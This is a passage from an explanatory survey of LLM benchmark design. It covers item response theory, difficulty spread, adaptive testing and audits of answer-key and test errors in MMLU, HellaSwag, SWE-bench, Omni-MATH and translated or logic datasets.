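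Pairwise judgement assumes that the judge can tell which item is harder. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026), a second study by the same medical-exam researchers, tested this for six open models. The best judge, Gemma 4 31B, picked the harder question in about 64% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right more than 80% of the time when the questions differed very widely in difficulty. Swapping the order of the questions changed its answer on 17% of the USMLE pairs and 14% of the PANCE pairs.

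Comparing questions in pairs still worked better than rating them one at a time. Gemma 4's pairwise verdicts correlated with human difficulty at 0.42 on the USMLE questions and 0.44 on the PANCE questions, against 0.35 and 0.41 for its direct ratings. Although 667 questions form 222,111 possible pairs, most judges reached about 95% of their final correlation with only 10 to 15 comparisons per question, or roughly 5,000 pairs at most. Extra comparisons did little to improve a poor judge. Gemma 3 27B's correlation on the USMLE questions rose from 0.16 with five comparisons per question to 0.17 with forty.

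When models rate difficulty directly, their ratings can cover too narrow a range. The medical-exam researchers asked models to place each question on a percentile scale from 0 to 100, so about a fifth of the questions belonged above 80. None of the three GPT-5.6 models rated any question above 72. A dataset builder who relied on such ratings would think the dataset had no very hard questions. Giving the models a written guide to what makes questions hard widened the range of their ratings, but all five commercial models then ranked the questions slightly or considerably worse.

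These tests all used human difficulty as the standard. A judge that does well on them may still be bad at predicting which items other language models will fail. Li and colleagues found that models were barely better than chance at predicting even their own mistakes. Elo ratings are therefore most useful for items that no one has tried yet, and actual results should replace them once available.

### The two-parameter IRT model

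The two-parameter version of IRT gives each model an ability θ, and gives each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. Let P be the probability that the model answers the item correctly. The odds of a correct answer are P / (1 − P), and the model assumes that their logarithm rises in a straight line with ability:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b).

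Taking the exponential of both sides and solving for P gives

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

When a model's ability equals the item's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the item's discrimination, a, is 1, a model one unit above the item's difficulty has a 73% chance and a model one unit below has a 27% chance. If a is 2, the chances are 88% and 12%, so the item separates the two models much better.

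Software estimates the abilities and difficulties by searching for the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. The zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary. For example, adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the probabilities. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, set the average ability of their 114 models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so a difficulty of 1.5 in their study would not mean the same as 1.5 in a study with weaker models.

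The one-parameter model gives every item the same discrimination. If every language model has answered every item, it ranks the items by the share of language models that failed them and changes only the distances between them. For a group of equally able language models, a drop in solve rate from 11% to 1% increases difficulty about six times as much as a drop from 50% to 40%. The two-parameter model can also change the order, because it takes into account which language models solved each item.

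On multiple-choice items, even a very weak model is sometimes right by luck. A third parameter, c, sets a floor for this, often 0.25 when there are four options. A fourth, d, sets a ceiling for the strongest models:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Land and Bikel use the ceiling mainly to look for wrong answer keys.

### How much one item reveals

Some items say much more than others about a model's ability. Fisher information measures this. For a right-or-wrong answer, it is the square of the rate at which P changes with ability, divided by the variance P(1 − P). In the two-parameter model P changes at the rate aP(1 − P), so the information is

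I = a²P(1 − P).

Information is highest when the item's difficulty matches the model's ability, and falls as the item becomes too easy or too hard.

| Ability minus difficulty | P, a = 1 | Information, a = 1 | P, a = 2 | Information, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 50% | 1.000 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 88% | 0.420 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 99.8% | 0.010 |

With a = 1, a matched item gives information of 0.25, and an item three units too easy or too hard gives 0.045. Replacing one matched item takes between five and six of the mismatched ones.

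Information from independent items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. A hundred matched items with a = 1 give a total of 25 and a standard error of 0.20. A hundred items that are three units too easy give a standard error of 0.47, and it would take about 550 of them to reach 0.20.

High discrimination (a) helps only when an item's difficulty is near the model's level. When the two match, an item with a = 2 gives four times as much information as one with a = 1, but when they are three units apart, it gives less than a quarter as much. An item that sharply separates weak models from average ones can therefore be useless for comparing the two best models.

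### When the assumptions fail

The two-parameter model assumes that a single ability, θ, explains the results. If a test mixes chemistry and law, θ becomes a blend of the two, weighted towards whichever has more items or separates the language models better. A good law question may then seem to have low discrimination because the language models that solve it are not the ones with the highest blended ability. More complex statistical models can allow for several abilities, but they don't always work better. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) found that a separate one-ability model for each of six benchmarks gave better results than models with several abilities or one model for all six benchmarks together.

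The second assumption, local independence, is that among models of the same ability, getting one item right doesn't change the chance of getting another right. The Cambridge reading questions probably violate this assumption, because 793 questions share 120 passages and a model that misunderstands a passage may miss several of its questions. The calculated total information is then too high. In an extreme case, ten copies of the same question would cut the calculated standard error by a factor of more than three without adding any evidence.

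IRT also needs enough models of different strengths. If every model solves an item, its estimated difficulty could be any sufficiently low number. Land and Bikel had to drop 1,685 items, about 8% of their data, because every generative model gave the same answer. They also left out models whose results were too similar to another model's, since near-copies add little information.

For most of their benchmarks, Sun and colleagues used only 12 models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, and ran each up to 32 times per item. The difficulty estimates changed little when they left out one model at a time. Twelve models this varied can be enough for the one-parameter version, though ranking the latest models would require more models near the top of the range.

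### Difficulty and separability of a whole dataset

A dataset also needs measures of its own, because two datasets with equally hard items on average can differ in how well they separate models. Islam and colleagues take two definitions from AutoBencher, an earlier tool for building benchmarks. A dataset's difficulty is the error rate of the best model tested, and its separability is the mean absolute deviation of the models' scores:

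Difficulty = 1 − max(sᵢ)

Separability = (1/M) Σ |sᵢ − s̄|,

where sᵢ is the score of model i, s̄ is the average score and M is the number of models. If five models score 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, the difficulty is 0.10. The average is 70%, the models are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20 points away from it, and the separability is 0.12.

Islam and colleagues tested 12 models on their textbook-based FLAME questions and on machine learning questions from two other benchmarks:

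| Dataset | Questions | Difficulty | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21 | 0.762 | 0.056 |
| MMLU-Pro | 85 | 0.200 | 0.067 |
| FLAME | 970 | 0.283 | 0.108 |

The hardest questions separated the models least. With only 21 questions, the small separability of Humanity's Last Exam could be noise. Twelve equally able models, each with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, would show a separability of about 0.06 by luck. The figure for FLAME is much too large for luck to explain. Islam and colleagues achieved this separability partly by keeping only questions that they had designed to be hard, after early trials in which the easy and medium ones did little to tell the models apart. Their personal finance questions were harder than those in an earlier benchmark, FinanceMath, but had lower separability, at 0.059 against 0.077.

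Both measures depend on which models are tested. Difficulty changes whenever a better model comes out. Separability can be high even if the best models are tied. For example, scores of 95%, 95%, 95%, 40% and 40% give a separability of 0.26, more than twice the figure in the five-model example above, although the test can't rank the top three. For a leaderboard, it makes more sense to calculate separability among only the leading models and compare it with the amount expected by chance.

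### Saturation and its opposite

A dataset is saturated when leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. This happens because the IRT curve flattens at the top. For example, if all items have a = 1, two models with abilities of 2 and 3 have expected scores of 38% and 62% on items of difficulty 2.5. On items of difficulty −2, their expected scores are 98.2% and 99.3%, so the gap shrinks from 24 points to about one.

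The curve is just as flat at the bottom. On items of difficulty 8, the same two models would score 0.2% and 0.7%. Until models improve, a new dataset that every model fails can't rank them any better than a saturated one can. A low score is also harder to interpret than a high one, because items that no model solves may be very difficult or may have wrong answers in the key.

A dataset that is saturated for the strongest models can still be useful for testing weaker ones, such as small models that run on a phone. Replacing every easy item whenever the strongest models improve would make the dataset less useful to people who use the weaker ones.

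### Matching the spread to the purpose

The information formula makes it possible to compare different spreads. The table gives the standard error of the ability estimate for three tests, each with 100 independent items and a = 1:

| Difficulty of the 100 items | Weak model (θ = −3) | Middling model (θ = 0) | Strong model (θ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 3 | 2.0 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| All at 0 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
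| Evenly spread from −4 to 4 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

A test ranks the leading models best when most of its items are near their level. Two models near θ = 3 that are half a unit apart would differ by about 1.8 standard errors on the test with all items at 3, but by only 1.1 on the evenly spread test. The concentrated test gives almost no information about a weak model, which would get nearly every question wrong. Some builders make a test hard by keeping the items that current models fail, but those items may not suit the leaders' level, and some may be flawed.

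Tracking progress over years requires a wide spread of difficulty, because a model that is weak today may have a much stronger successor, and both need meaningful scores on the same scale. Of the three tests, the evenly spread one is the most precise only for the weak model, but it works reasonably well at all three levels. Items that no model can solve yet are worth including because they become informative later.

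If a test is used to pass or fail models, the difficulty of its items should be close to the pass mark. Suppose a company will use only models with an ability of at least 0. The test with all items at 0 is most precise for models near 0, which are the hardest to pass or fail correctly. It measures a model at θ = 3 less precisely, but that model is still more than six standard errors above the mark, so the company can safely pass it. If the company instead requires that a model almost never fail simple tasks, the test needs many easy items, even though they would be of little use on a leaderboard.

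If a score is meant to predict how well a model will serve its users, the test items should have the same mix of difficulty as the users' questions. Suppose model A gets 95% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, and model B gets 90% and 50%. A scores higher if fewer than a third of the questions are hard, and B scores higher if more are. This reversal could not happen under a one-ability IRT model, because the abler language model would have the better chance on every item and the mix would change only the size of its lead. Such a reversal is a sign that easy and hard items measure partly different things.

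Sun and colleagues suggest spreading difficulty evenly over the whole range when no one has chosen a purpose for the benchmark. They argue that if nobody knows where on the scale two models differ, any other spread could put few items there. To measure how far a benchmark is from an even spread, they rescale its item difficulties to run from 0 to 1 and use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the items would have to move. For example, four items at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would have to move to 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The moves are 0.025, 0.175, 0.325 and 0.475, so the distance is 0.25.

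Of the 25 benchmarks that Sun and colleagues measured, 10 had a distance of at least 0.10. ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, had the largest, at 0.178. GPQA-Diamond's was 0.080. Because difficulty is scaled from 0 to 1 within each benchmark, a small distance doesn't mean that the items suit any particular model. A set of very easy questions could be evenly spread on its own scale and still be saturated.

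They also found that eight benchmarks had a gap of at least 0.10, meaning a stretch of the difficulty scale with no items. Gaps are normal in small datasets. If 30 difficulties were drawn at random from an even spread, the largest gap would be about 0.13 on average, and the three 30-question sets from the AIME mathematics contest had gaps between 0.12 and 0.18. HumanEval's largest gap, 0.165, is more surprising because the dataset has 164 programming problems, and with that many, chance would usually leave a largest gap of only about 0.03.

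Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only on items within a gap in a benchmark's difficulty range, the benchmark may not detect the improvement at all, however many times someone repeats the test. This is a worst case, because in the IRT model they used to place the items, a rise in ability improves a model's chances on every item, and most of all on those near its level. A large gap therefore makes a benchmark less sensitive to progress at that level, but items on either side would probably still register some of it.

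### Choosing items to fit each model

No fixed set of items can be the right difficulty for every model, but evaluators can give different models different items. Schools have long used computerised adaptive tests, which give a student harder questions after right answers and easier ones after wrong answers. Hofmann and colleagues adapted this method for language models and called their version Fluid Benchmarking.

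The method starts by fitting the two-parameter model to existing results, here from 102 language models on six benchmarks, including MMLU. A new model then answers one item, and the software estimates its ability from the response. The software calculates how much information each unused item would give at that ability and picks the item with the most. This repeats until the model has answered a set number of items. The final score is the estimated ability rather than the percentage correct, because a strong model and a weak one may both get about half of their items right.

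Hofmann and colleagues tested this on saved copies of six models from different points in their training, using two measures for which lower is better. The first, rank distance, measures validity by how far a model's estimated rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another benchmark for the same ability. The second is how much scores fluctuated from one saved copy to the next.

| Method | Rank distance, 50 items | Variation, 50 items | Rank distance, 500 items | Variation, 500 items |
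|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage correct | 15.2 | 19.1 | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 11.1 | 15.7 | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 8.8 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 4.9 |

In Fluid Benchmarking, scoring with item response theory (IRT) accounts for most of the improvement in rank distance, while item selection accounts for most of the reduction in variation. With 500 items, item selection hardly affects rank distance any more but still cuts variation by more than half. On MMLU, Fluid Benchmarking had better validity and less variation than a random selection of fifty times as many items.

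The method can also stop early, once the standard error is small enough. In one training run, it needed about 20 items at the start and more than 80 midway, so a fixed number would have been too many at the start or too few midway.

Adaptive selection also delays saturation. Late in the training of OLMo2-7B, the model's accuracy on random items from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, stopped rising consistently. With adaptive selection, its estimated ability on the same benchmark kept rising, because the selected items were harder and the model was still learning to solve them.

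This works only while the benchmark has harder items left and IRT can estimate their difficulty. Items that none of the original 102 models solved all get the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is better than all of them will quickly reach those items, and the difficulty estimates can't be used to choose the most suitable ones. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the IRT model regularly with new results. They tested the method on models in training, with at most 65 billion parameters, so their results don't show how well it ranks the strongest current models.

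### Choosing items that discriminate

Another approach is to give every model the same fixed test, with items chosen for their discrimination. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MetaEval*, define discrimination differently from the two-parameter model. They assume that a model either has the knowledge an item requires or lacks it, and that a model with more ability is more likely to have it. A model that lacks the knowledge has some tendency to choose each answer option. Having the knowledge adds an amount d, the item's discrimination, to the tendency to choose the correct option.

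Suppose an item has four equally appealing options. A model that doesn't know the answer picks the correct option 25% of the time. If d is 2.2, a model that knows the answer picks the correct option with probability exp(2.2) / (exp(2.2) + 3), or 75%. If d is 0, knowing the answer makes no difference, and if d is negative, models that should know the answer are less likely than other models to choose the option in the key.

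*MetaEval* fitted this to the results of 213 models on five benchmarks and sorted each benchmark's items into five groups by discrimination. Rankings based on the most discriminating group correlated with the full-benchmark rankings at 0.90 on average. On some benchmarks, rankings based on the least discriminating group correlated negatively with the full rankings, so models that did better overall tended to do worse on those items. GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, had many items with negative discrimination. Such items may have wrong answer keys or reward a misleading shortcut that weaker models take.

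To build a smaller test, the researchers grouped items with similar discrimination, option appeal and ability requirements, and took one item from each group. They then combined a model's score on those items with a prediction of its score on the rest. With 300 of MMLU-Pro's roughly 12,000 questions, they estimated full scores with an average error of 1.2%. Across the five benchmarks, the average error was 2.3%. This is accurate enough to track a model during training or find weak candidates, but the leading models' scores often differ by less than that.

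Giving discriminating items more weight can also change a ranking. When items were weighted in proportion to their discrimination, two of the top ten models on MuSR moved five places, while the top six on MMLU-Pro kept their positions. The new ranking isn't necessarily better. An item has high discrimination here if models' results on it closely track their abilities as estimated from the rest of the benchmark, so the weighting gives more influence to whatever the benchmark already mostly measures.

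Selecting questions by discrimination alone can harm coverage. If a chemistry test has 95 questions on physical chemistry and five on organic chemistry, and different models are good at each, the organic questions will tend to have low discrimination. Removing them would make the test more consistent but a worse measure of chemistry. One way to avoid this is to set the number of questions for each topic first, then choose the most informative ones within each.

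## What counts as an error, and how common are errors?

A flaw in the question, the answer options, the answer key or the grader can make a right response count as wrong, or a wrong one count as right. Auditors have reported errors in anywhere from about 1% of a dataset to every item they sampled. Datasets differ in quality, but much of this range comes from differences in what auditors counted as an error and which items they checked.

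### Five kinds of flaw in multiple-choice questions

Gema, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, sorted the flaws in MMLU into five types. For each item, their reviewers checked, in order, whether the question was clear, whether the options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the answer key gave that option. They also looked up the item's original source where they could. The labelled items make up a dataset called MMLU-Redux. The table gives a real example of each type and the number of items of that type among the first 3,000 they checked, which came from 30 subjects.

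| Flaw | Example from MMLU | Count in 3,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | An argument that Timothy is spoiled and therefore inedible, with no question after it | 85 |
| Unclear options | Astronomy options that show 10¹⁶ as 1016 | 24 |
| No correct answer | Chemistry questions that lost their fifth option, which was the right one | 30 |
| Several correct answers | A logic question that accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C but not F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, which means the same | 35 |
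| Wrong key | A question on preventing Ebola outbreaks, where the key is to send EU and US army teams to West Africa | 84 |

The textbook's answer to the Ebola question is to rebuild medical infrastructure and train staff. Of the 84 wrong keys, 54 come from two subjects, Virology and College Chemistry. Each item has only one label, so a vague question that also had a wrong key would count only as unclear, and the true number of wrong keys may be somewhat higher.

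Many of these flaws came from copying the questions, not from writing them. The argument about Timothy originally came with an instruction to pick the fallacy it commits. In College Chemistry, when a question ran over several lines, part of it sometimes became option A and the original option D disappeared. Some Business Ethics items contain only the last line of a longer question.

Whether other cases count as errors depends on how strict the reviewer is. MMLU's law questions assume US law without saying so, and don't distinguish between jurisdictions whose rules may differ. The answer key for one accounting question gives $242,000, although the exact result is $241,843. For a question about how corrupt Ethiopians thought their political parties were in 2013, one reputable source supports the answer key and another contradicts it.

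The five types also leave out problems that can be found only by comparing questions. About 20% of the College Physics questions were duplicates, but the count shows no flaws for the subject because each copy is fine on its own.

### From the sample to the whole of MMLU

The two error rates that readers may see for MMLU, "more than 9%" and 6.49%, come from the same project, in which 14 experts checked 100 randomly chosen items per subject. The 9% figure covers the first 30 subjects, although the counts in the table above add up to 258 flawed items, or 8.6%. Gema and colleagues then extended the audit to all 57 subjects, or 5,700 items. Only about 3% of items in the added subjects had flaws, so the share for the whole sample fell to 5.9%.

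The sample gives every subject equal weight, but the subjects in MMLU vary in size from 100 questions to 1,534. To estimate the rate for the whole dataset, each subject's rate has to count in proportion to its size:

error rate = Σ Nₛrₛ / Σ Nₛ,

where Nₛ is the number of items in subject s and rₛ is the flawed share of its sample. This raises the estimate from 5.9% to 6.49%, mainly because of Professional Law. That subject is by far the largest, and 18% of its sampled items were flawed. This implies about 276 flawed law questions, or 30% of all the flawed questions in MMLU's test set, although law made up less than 2% of the sample.

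The method is not precise enough to justify the two decimal places. With only 100 law questions in the sample, chance alone could move the estimate for the whole dataset by about 0.8 percentage points either way. The reviewers' judgements on borderline items add uncertainty.

Virology was the worst subject: 57 of its 100 sampled questions had flaws, including 33 with wrong answer keys. It has only 166 questions, so its flaws affect less than 1% of the test set. But in several of the worst subjects, removing the flawed questions changed how the models ranked.

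### Counting typos and absurd options

The rate depends heavily on what counts as a flaw, and HellaSwag is a good example. In this test of common sense, a model reads the start of a short text and chooses the most sensible of four endings. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 items in the public validation set for a list of possible problems:

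| Problem | Share of items |
|---|---|
| An ending other than the key is the best one | 1.1% |
| More than one ending is correct | 8.0% |
| Typos or grammar errors in the opening text | 30.9% |
| Typos or grammar errors in the wrong endings | 68.6% |
| Wrong endings that are completely implausible | 85.1% |

An earlier audit by another author found errors in 36% of a sample of 300 HellaSwag items. These figures needn't contradict each other, since an audit that counts only wrong answer keys will get a very different total from one that also counts bad grammar. A model assigned the labels, though on a smaller sample its labels agreed with people's labels about as well as the people agreed with each other.

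Under the definition used here, an item is clearly flawed if its marked answer is wrong or if several of its endings are correct. A typo usually doesn't change the right answer, but it can affect difficulty. One small model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 62% overall, 59% on items with language errors in the opening text, and 65% on items with such errors in the wrong endings.

Implausible endings are harder to classify. One of them recommends car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". A model that rejects this ending is right, and so is the answer key, but the model may not have needed any common sense. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the opening text and gave ten models only the endings, all ten still chose the correct ending on 18% of the questions. Ten models guessing independently would all be right on about one question in a million. Correcting the answer key wouldn't fix this serious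 problem with the benchmark's validity.

### When software tests are the grader

SWE-bench takes its programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code to solve the problem. The grader then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some check that the problem is gone, and others check that the rest of the program still works. The changed code must pass all of them.

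In 2024 OpenAI had professional developers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three people on each, and kept 500 that its announcement, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, described as "verified to be non-problematic". A second audit followed in February 2026, and 59.4% of the tasks in it had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

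The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that the engineers examined, out of 500 in SWE-bench Verified. These were the tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. About 82 of them were flawed, or 16% of the whole set. This is a minimum, because the other 362 tasks got no such review. Choosing tasks that a model often fails helps find tests that reject correct solutions, but is likely to miss tests that accept incomplete ones.

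About 49 of the 82 tasks had tests that were too narrow, meaning that they accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a correct solution with a different function name fails. Another 26 tasks had tests that were too wide, meaning that they checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three bugs, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

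If all 82 tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. But a model can pass an unfair test if it remembers the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the software's release notes. Here the flaw increases the advantage from contamination, because a model that has only the description is less likely to pass.

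OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then inspected these tasks, ran their tests and studied how models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision on each. They found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and their reviews identified 249 as broken (34.1% of the benchmark). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall. Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

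Three of the four categories of flaws mostly cause correct solutions to fail. Overly strict tests require details of the solution that the prompt doesn't specify. Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce. Misleading prompts point to the wrong behaviour. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description called for one space, but the hidden test required two.

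Tests with low coverage let incomplete solutions pass. For example, if a task is to let users register without an email address, but every test supplies one, a model can pass without making the change. Low coverage was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, but in only 4.1% according to the agents.

### How a model can pass 80% when 30% is broken

The best model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score 72.6% by the agents' count of broken tasks, and 65.9% by the engineers' count.

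A score of 80.3% means that the model passed 587 tasks. Only 531 tasks are sound by the agents' count, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The minimum rises to 105 by the engineers' count.

Low-coverage tests explain part of this, since they are often easier to pass than sound tests. But they were the main problem in only about 30 tasks by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers', so at least 26 passes by the first count, or 36 by the second, were on tasks with other flaws.

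A model can still pass a broken task. A strict test rejects many correct solutions, but a model may happen to write the one it accepts, perhaps by following the naming habits in the surrounding code. Models may also remember some solutions from training, although in February OpenAI had found contamination to be rarer and less severe on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete original solution. Some of the flagged tasks may also be fair. It isn't clear how much each of these contributes.

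Some tasks marked as passed may have incomplete solutions, and some marked as failed may have correct ones, so the 80.3% is not the share of tasks the model really solved. These errors partly cancel out, but we can't tell by how much from the score alone.

### When a model is the grader

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues tested language models as graders on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems (*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, 2026). The usual grader for Omni-MATH is Omni-Judge, a language model trained to decide whether a final answer matches the answer key.

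As a first step, a mathematician cleaned the dataset, reading every problem twice and editing 647 of them (14.6%), often only to fix formatting or restore missing text. More seriously, 247 problems (5.6%) need an image, can't be solved as written, or don't suit a grader that looks for one exact answer. Of these, 115 ask for a proof, 61 originally came with an image, 54 ask for an estimate, and 25 are unusable for other reasons, such as containing their own solution. A few belong to more than one group.

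One problem asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown" but includes no figure. GPT-5 asked for the missing figure, and Omni-Judge marked this wrong. GPT-5 gave similar responses to 28 of the 61 image problems. Omni-Judge marked 27 of these responses wrong, and GPT-5 mini, tested as an alternative grader, marked all 28 wrong. On one estimation problem, GPT-5's estimate would have earned 18.44 out of 20 points under the contest's rules but received no credit.

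The two graders also disagreed about answers to the 4,181 remaining problems, including 338 of GPT-5's. Two mathematicians checked 100 of those 338 disagreements. Excluding cases where the dataset itself was at fault, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements they checked. In one case it failed to recognise that two fractions were equal because only one was in its simplest form.

The 96.4% applies only to answers on which the graders disagreed. Scaled up from the sample to all of GPT-5's answers, it means that Omni-Judge misgraded about 7% of them, plus any that both graders got wrong. That is still a large error when leading models score within a few points of each other. The errors also didn't affect all models equally. On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge gave Gemini 3 Pro a score 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini gave it, but gave Kimi K2 Thinking a score about 4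 points higher.

In 14 of the 100 disagreements, the cause was an error that remained in the dataset after the cleaning, usually a wrong or incomplete answer key. The mathematician who cleaned the problems hadn't systematically checked the keys. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, but 9 and 2 also work, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a complete answer. GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because its instructions were to trust the key, while Omni-Judge marked it right, but for the wrong reasons.

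### Flaws from machine translation

Translation can introduce flaws into items that were sound in the original language. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, sampled items from 12 Icelandic benchmarks. Three of the researchers labelled each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. The results for five translated benchmarks were:

| Icelandic benchmark | Translated by | Items checked | Result |
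|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Machine | 250 | None valid |
| MMLU | Machine | 28 | Under 10% valid |
| ARC, EuroEval's version | Machine | 112 | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
| ARC, Miðeind's version | Machine | 112 | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
| WinoGrande | People | 109 | None severely flawed |

ARC is a set of science questions from US schools. EuroEval, a leaderboard for European languages, and Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company, both use Icelandic translations of ARC by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two translations differ quite a lot in quality, even though the same model produced them. Miðeind's version adapts names to Icelandic, which usually works well, but it turned Louis Pasteur into "Louis Guðmundsson" in a question about how his process for treating milk benefits people. One published question in EuroEval's version consists only of the Icelandic word for "gases",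 repeated 399 times.

Belebele, a reading test, was supposed to have been translated by humans. In one item the correct answer is the country Turkey, but the Icelandic version uses the word for the bird. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators used machine translation for at least some items.

These results are not quite error rates in the sense used here, because the reviewers also marked down clumsy or ungrammatical Icelandic, and a model may understand a clumsy question and answer it correctly. The reviewers often disagreed about how bad an item was. On HellaSwag their agreement was only 0.22, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, although none of them considered any item valid. The MMLU result is weaker evidence, since it comes from only 28 items and agreement was also low, at 0.31. Even so, the contrast with WinoGrande is large, and is a strong reason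 to have native speakers check translated items before anyone uses them.

### Errors in formal logic datasets

High error rates also occur in English datasets when the answers are hard to write. FOLIO and MALLS contain English text with translations into first-order logic, a formal language in which computers can check whether a conclusion follows. A model has to produce a formula logically equivalent to the one in the answer key. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) found wrong formulas in 117 of the 275 items in FOLIO's validation set (42.5%) and in 42 of the first 100 test items in MALLS. MALLS's creators had generated it with GPT-4 and described the test items as human-checked.

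Some of the faulty formulas broke the rules of the notation, for example with mismatched brackets, but most were valid and didn't mean the same as the English. Errors like these can lower a good model's score. Gemma 4 31B scored 50.9% with the original FOLIO data and 74.2% with the corrected version.

FOLIO's error rate of 42.5% depends partly on what counts as one item. The set consists of 202 single-sentence conclusions and 73 stories of about six sentences each, and a story counts as wrong if any of its sentences is wrong. If errors were independent and equally common in every sentence, an error rate of 27% per sentence would produce the 42.5% rate per item.

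Brunello and colleagues separately counted ambiguous sentences, which have more than one reasonable translation. The answer key contains only one, so a model can be marked wrong for a correct formula. These items are also flawed by the definition used here, and including them raises the rate of flawed items from 42.5% to 47% for FOLIO and from 42% to 74% for MALLS.

FOLIO also has a second kind of answer key, which labels each conclusion as true, false or unknown given its story. Of these 202 labels, 17 (8.4%) were wrong. FOLIO therefore has a much lower error rate as a test of reasoning than as a test of translation.

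Logic datasets can be more reliable than this. The researchers also reviewed 213 items from a collection of student exercises that course instructors had validated with an automatic tool. They found no wrong formulas, but 18 of the sentences were ambiguous.

### Why the error rates can't be ranked

| Dataset | What the auditors counted | Sample | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Unclear questions or options, wrong keys, no correct answer or several | 100 items from each of 57 subjects | 6.49%, weighted by subject size |
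| HellaSwag | Items where the key isn't the best ending | All 10,042 validation items | 1.1% |
| HellaSwag | Items with several correct endings | All 10,042 validation items | 8.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Serious flaws in tests or descriptions | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | 59.4%, or at least 16% of all 500 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Tests too strict or too weak, prompts incomplete or misleading | 286 flagged tasks out of 731 | 27.4% or 34.1% of all 731 |
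| Omni-MATH | Problems that need an image, a proof or an estimate, or are unusable | All 4,428 problems | 5.6% |
| HellaSwag in Icelandic | Any error in language or content | 250 random items | 100% |
| FOLIO | Wrong logical formulas | All 275 validation items | 42.5% |
| MALLS | Wrong logical formulas | First 100 test items | 42% |

The Omni-MATH figure leaves out wrong answer keys, which made up about a third of the flaws in MMLU's first 30 subjects, so this table doesn't show that Omni-MATH is cleaner than MMLU. Similarly, MALLS looks about as reliable as FOLIO only if ambiguous sentences don't count as errors.

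Error rates also depend on how the items were chosen. A random sample gives a fair estimate for the whole dataset, but tasks chosen because a model failed them give a much higher rate. The amount of scrutiny matters too, since engineers and AI agents got different totals for the same 286 tasks. Longer items have more places for errors, so a programming task with many tests isn't directly comparable to a one-line question.

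Comparisons are much more reliable within a single audit, where the same people apply the same labels to similar samples. For example, three reviewers checked 112 items from each of two translations of ARC and found Miðeind's better than EuroEval's.

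## How are errors found?

Auditors find errors in three main ways. Experts can review a random sample of items. Researchers can look for items where many models give the same answer and it differs from the key. They can also use statistical software to search a table of right and wrong answers for items with unusual patterns.

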